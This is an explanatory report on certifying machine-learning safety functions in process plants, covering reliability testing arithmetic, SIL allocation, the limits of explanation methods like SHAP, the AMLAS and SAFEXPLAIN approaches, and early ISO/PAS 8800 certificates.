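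Simulation makes the number of tests manageable. A simulator that runs 100 times faster than the plant can run a ten-minute upset in six seconds and 2,995 upsets in about five hours. Assessors have relied on large numbers of tests before. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a target PFD of 0.0001 for the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Demonstrating that target by the classical method takes between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands.

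However, both versions of the single-neuron trip pass all 2,995 upsets unless the simulator includes flow-meter faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a long run of successes can mean either that the software has no faults or that the tests are so similar that passing one means passing all. If an assessor thinks the software may be faultless, more successes cannot lower their confidence. For an assessor who rules this out, a very long run can eventually lower confidence, because it makes it more likely that the tests are too similar. An assessor might believe that a one-line comparison with 7 bar is faultless, but has little reason to believe this of a network with 385 parameters.

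The supplier also needs to keep the test cases secret from the developers. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* that a model could memorise a predictable catalogue of tests. They suggest that the certification authority create its own representative test data that the developers haven't seen.

By the same arithmetic, a single failure raises the number of demands needed to support the claim from 299 to 473. Cautious Bayesian methods, in which the assessor assumes as little as possible beforehand, can require far more. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) found that after a few failures such a method needed roughly ten times as many demands as a common alternative, and in some cases no number of later successes was enough. If engineers respond to the failure by retraining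 the network, they have a new network and should start counting again from zero.

### Whether a SIL can apply to AI

Even 299 failure-free demands on the network would not establish SIL 2 for the trip, because the PFD limit of 0.01 applies to the whole function. The shut-off valve, tested once a year, has a PFD of 0.0044, which leaves 0.0056 for the sensor, the computer and the network. If the network gets 0.003 of that, the supplier needs about 1,000 failure-free demands. SIL 2 also requires a controlled development process, requirements traceability and an independent assessment, and explaining the network's decisions does not replace any of these.

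Specialists disagree about whether a network's errors belong in this sum. Braband and Schäbe (2020), of the rail supplier Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland respectively, argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that they do. In their view, the required SIL depends on the consequences of a failure, and the hazard analysis treats the control system as a black box, so using AI doesn't change the requirement. They regard a learned model as a statistical model that will sometimes be wrong, and assign it part of the allowance for random failures. In their SIL 1 example, they split the PFD limit of 0.1 equally between the hardware and the algorithm. Half of the algorithm's 0.05 covers wrong classifications, and the other half covers the chance that the estimates of how often these occur are wrong because the data is limited.

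However, a network's errors are systematic failures, and only the arrival of the readings that trigger them is random. An error probability measured on one set of upsets applies to future upsets only if they resemble that set.

Braband and Schäbe accept much of this. They require representative data, a way to detect outliers and an analysis of the model, which the supplier must disclose to the assessor. Their example has only one input, and they assume they know its statistical distribution. They challenge other researchers to provide a safety argument for a model that sorts points on a plane into two groups when nobody knows the true boundary. If nobody can, they write, at least some kinds of AI are unusable for safety.

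They also doubt that a good service record can replace the analysis. For SIL 1 they ask for three million hours without a failure, which would take 342 years on a single column. They see two ways to avoid the problem. The AI can be given no safety-relevant task, or a simpler system with the required SIL can check its decisions and block dangerous ones. On the column, a conventional trip already limits what the learned controller can do.

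A supplier could still try to use explanations in the way that assessors use good development practice. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) sets out a theory of how such practice supports a probability. It raises the assessor's confidence that the software has no faults, and software without faults doesn't fail:

PFD = P(software has a fault) × P(failure on a demand, if it has a fault)

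For example, if an assessor is 95% sure the software is faultless, and a faulty version would fail on one demand in ten, the PFD is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Explanations that reveal how the whole network works might raise the 95%. But the theory was a proposal for experimental testing in 2014. There is also no accepted way to calculate how much more confident an assessor should be after reading 1,000 explained decisions, so the supplier would have to justify the figure by other means.

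### What explanations can contribute

Explanations can still help engineers find faults and decide what to test. Suppose an engineer collects attributions for 200 simulated upsets, and they assign 60% of the credit for the learned trip's decisions to cooling-water flow and only 5% to pressure. The engineer fixes the flow reading at its normal value, runs the upsets again, and finds that the valve stays open at 7 bar in 30 of them. These failures prove what the attributions suggested, that the network relies on the wrong sensor. After the team retrains the network, new tests can support the safety case.

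The same finding improves the hazard analysis. If nobody had listed "flow meter reads normal while cooling fails" as a hazard, engineers can now add it, with its own requirement and test. Similarly, Priyadershi and colleagues consider SHAP useful for suggesting causes to investigate, but don't accept it as the main evidence for hazard analysis or incident investigation. SHAP ranked the real disturbance among its top five inputs in 52.9% of the cases in which the driving model's path had gone wrong but its written reasoning hadn't changed, so an investigator who looked only at the top five would have missed the cause in nearly half of them.

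Explanations can also help detect drift. If the model's parameters and the baseline are fixed, attributions change only when the inputs do. Suppose pressure's average share of the attribution falls from 70% in spring to 50% in autumn. The column may be running under new conditions, or a sensor may be losing accuracy, and an engineer should find out which. A chart of the sensor readings might reveal the same change with less effort.

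Locherer and colleagues, some of whom work for the sensor manufacturer ifm electronic, suggest monitoring the claims in the safety case directly. For a system that detects people, they would raise a warning if it missed a person in more than, say, five successive images, because the claim that it detects people reliably would no longer hold. For the column, engineers might assume in the safety case that the pressure passes 6 bar at most four times a year. A fifth alarm within a year would invalidate that assumption, and the decision records would help them find out why.

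After an incident, a record complete enough to replay the decision usually matters more than an explanation of the decision, though an attribution may help investigators choose which possible cause to test first.

Hospitals face a similar question. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes making explanations a routine part of the existing safety process for health software in England's NHS. It treats results from SHAP and LIME as evidence for identifying and controlling risks. Both methods have known problems with faithfulness, which would also affect that evidence.

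### AMLAS

The University of York's AMLAS method is among the most complete published guides to building a safety case for a machine-learning component. It has six stages, which might look like this for the learned trip:

| Stage | Work on the learned trip |
|---|---|
| Scope | Take over the requirement to stop the steam at 7 bar, and describe the column and its other safeguards |
| Requirements | Turn it into measurable limits on the network's output, including with noisy or failed sensors |
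| Data | Specify which upsets the data must contain, and keep separate sets for training, internal tests and verification |
| Learning | Train the network and record why the team chose its type and settings |
| Verification | Test or prove every requirement, using data the developers have not seen |
| Deployment | Install the network, test it with the real equipment and log erroneous behaviour |

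*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, and its full AMLAS safety case contains 34 pieces of evidence. Explanations have a small role in the method. Hawkins and colleagues always require evidence of performance and robustness, but they call interpretability a "soft constraint" that counts as a safety requirement only if developers can link it to a safety outcome. For example, an operator who has to check the trip's recommendation before acting must be able to understand it.

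Developers then have to test the explanation on people. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing eye disease that also produces a map of the tissue in the scan. To check whether the maps are clear enough, developers could show clinicians the maps without the diagnosis. A plant could similarly show operators the explanation of a trip decision without the decision itself, and ask what they think the decision was.

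AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning on stored data, so it fits the learned trip better than the reinforcement-learning controller on the steam valve. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, using a delivery vehicle as its example, and leaves a trial on a physical robot to future work. In reinforcement learning, the reward affects which situations the policy explores, so developers can't settle the data before they design the training.

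### SAFEXPLAIN

From October 2022 to September 2025, the EU project SAFEXPLAIN tried to make AI certifiable in cars, trains and spacecraft. None of its case studies concerned process control. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center led six partners, including exida Development, part of a group known for functional-safety certification.

SAFEXPLAIN used "explainable" in an unusually broad sense. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, it aimed for designs that let people explain why a system satisfies its functional-safety requirements, with end-to-end traceability. Such an explanation is much closer to requirements traceability than to an output such as "pressure 70%".

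SAFEXPLAIN's development process, *AI-FSM* (2024), supplements conventional functional safety management with steps that ordinary software development lacks, such as preparing training data. The project also designed safety patterns, standard architectures for different uses of AI. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* distinguishes AI that supplies additional safety information, AI that intervenes in managing safety, and AI that performs the safety function. Other software monitors whether the inputs differ from the training data and whether a prediction can be trusted.

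In the space case study, a model estimates a satellite's position from camera images as another spacecraft approaches it. The automotive case concerned assisted braking, and the rail case was meant to help detect anomalies in signalling or onboard equipment. insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes a demonstration in which the AI influenced decisions but did not make them alone. In a later live demonstration, the partners added sensor noise, delayed the images and disturbed the model. AIKO, the company that led the space study, reports in *SAFEXPLAIN* that the diagnostics detected every anomaly. It doesn't give the number of anomalies or the rate of false alarms, and the team chose the anomalies itself, so the result gives little basis for estimating a PFD.

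CORDIS reports that "relevant entities in the domain" had assessed the development process positively by March 2024, but doesn't name them. The assessment covered the process, and the case studies were still unfinished at the time. A verdict from exida could not have been independent because exida helped develop the project's results, as its *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025) shows.

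### Certificates so far

No published certificate appears to exist for a learned function that performs a trip in a process plant. Locherer and colleagues find that the EU's official assessment bodies do not yet accept any concrete, systematic method for assessing AI safety components. They propose using safety cases for this, although neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation mentions them. exida offers assessments of machine learning, but in *Bridging the Gap between AI Standards and Safe AI* (2025) it called handling machine-learning risks in safety-critical tasks "an open problem".

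The car industry has gone further, with certificates under ISO/PAS 8800, its specification for AI safety in road vehicles. Automotive World reports that SGS-TÜV Saar certified the Chinese manufacturer Geely Auto after an independent audit. In August 2026, TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certificate under the specification, for a development centre of Dongfeng Motor. This certificate covers the centre's management processes, so it doesn't certify that any particular network in a Dongfeng car is safe.
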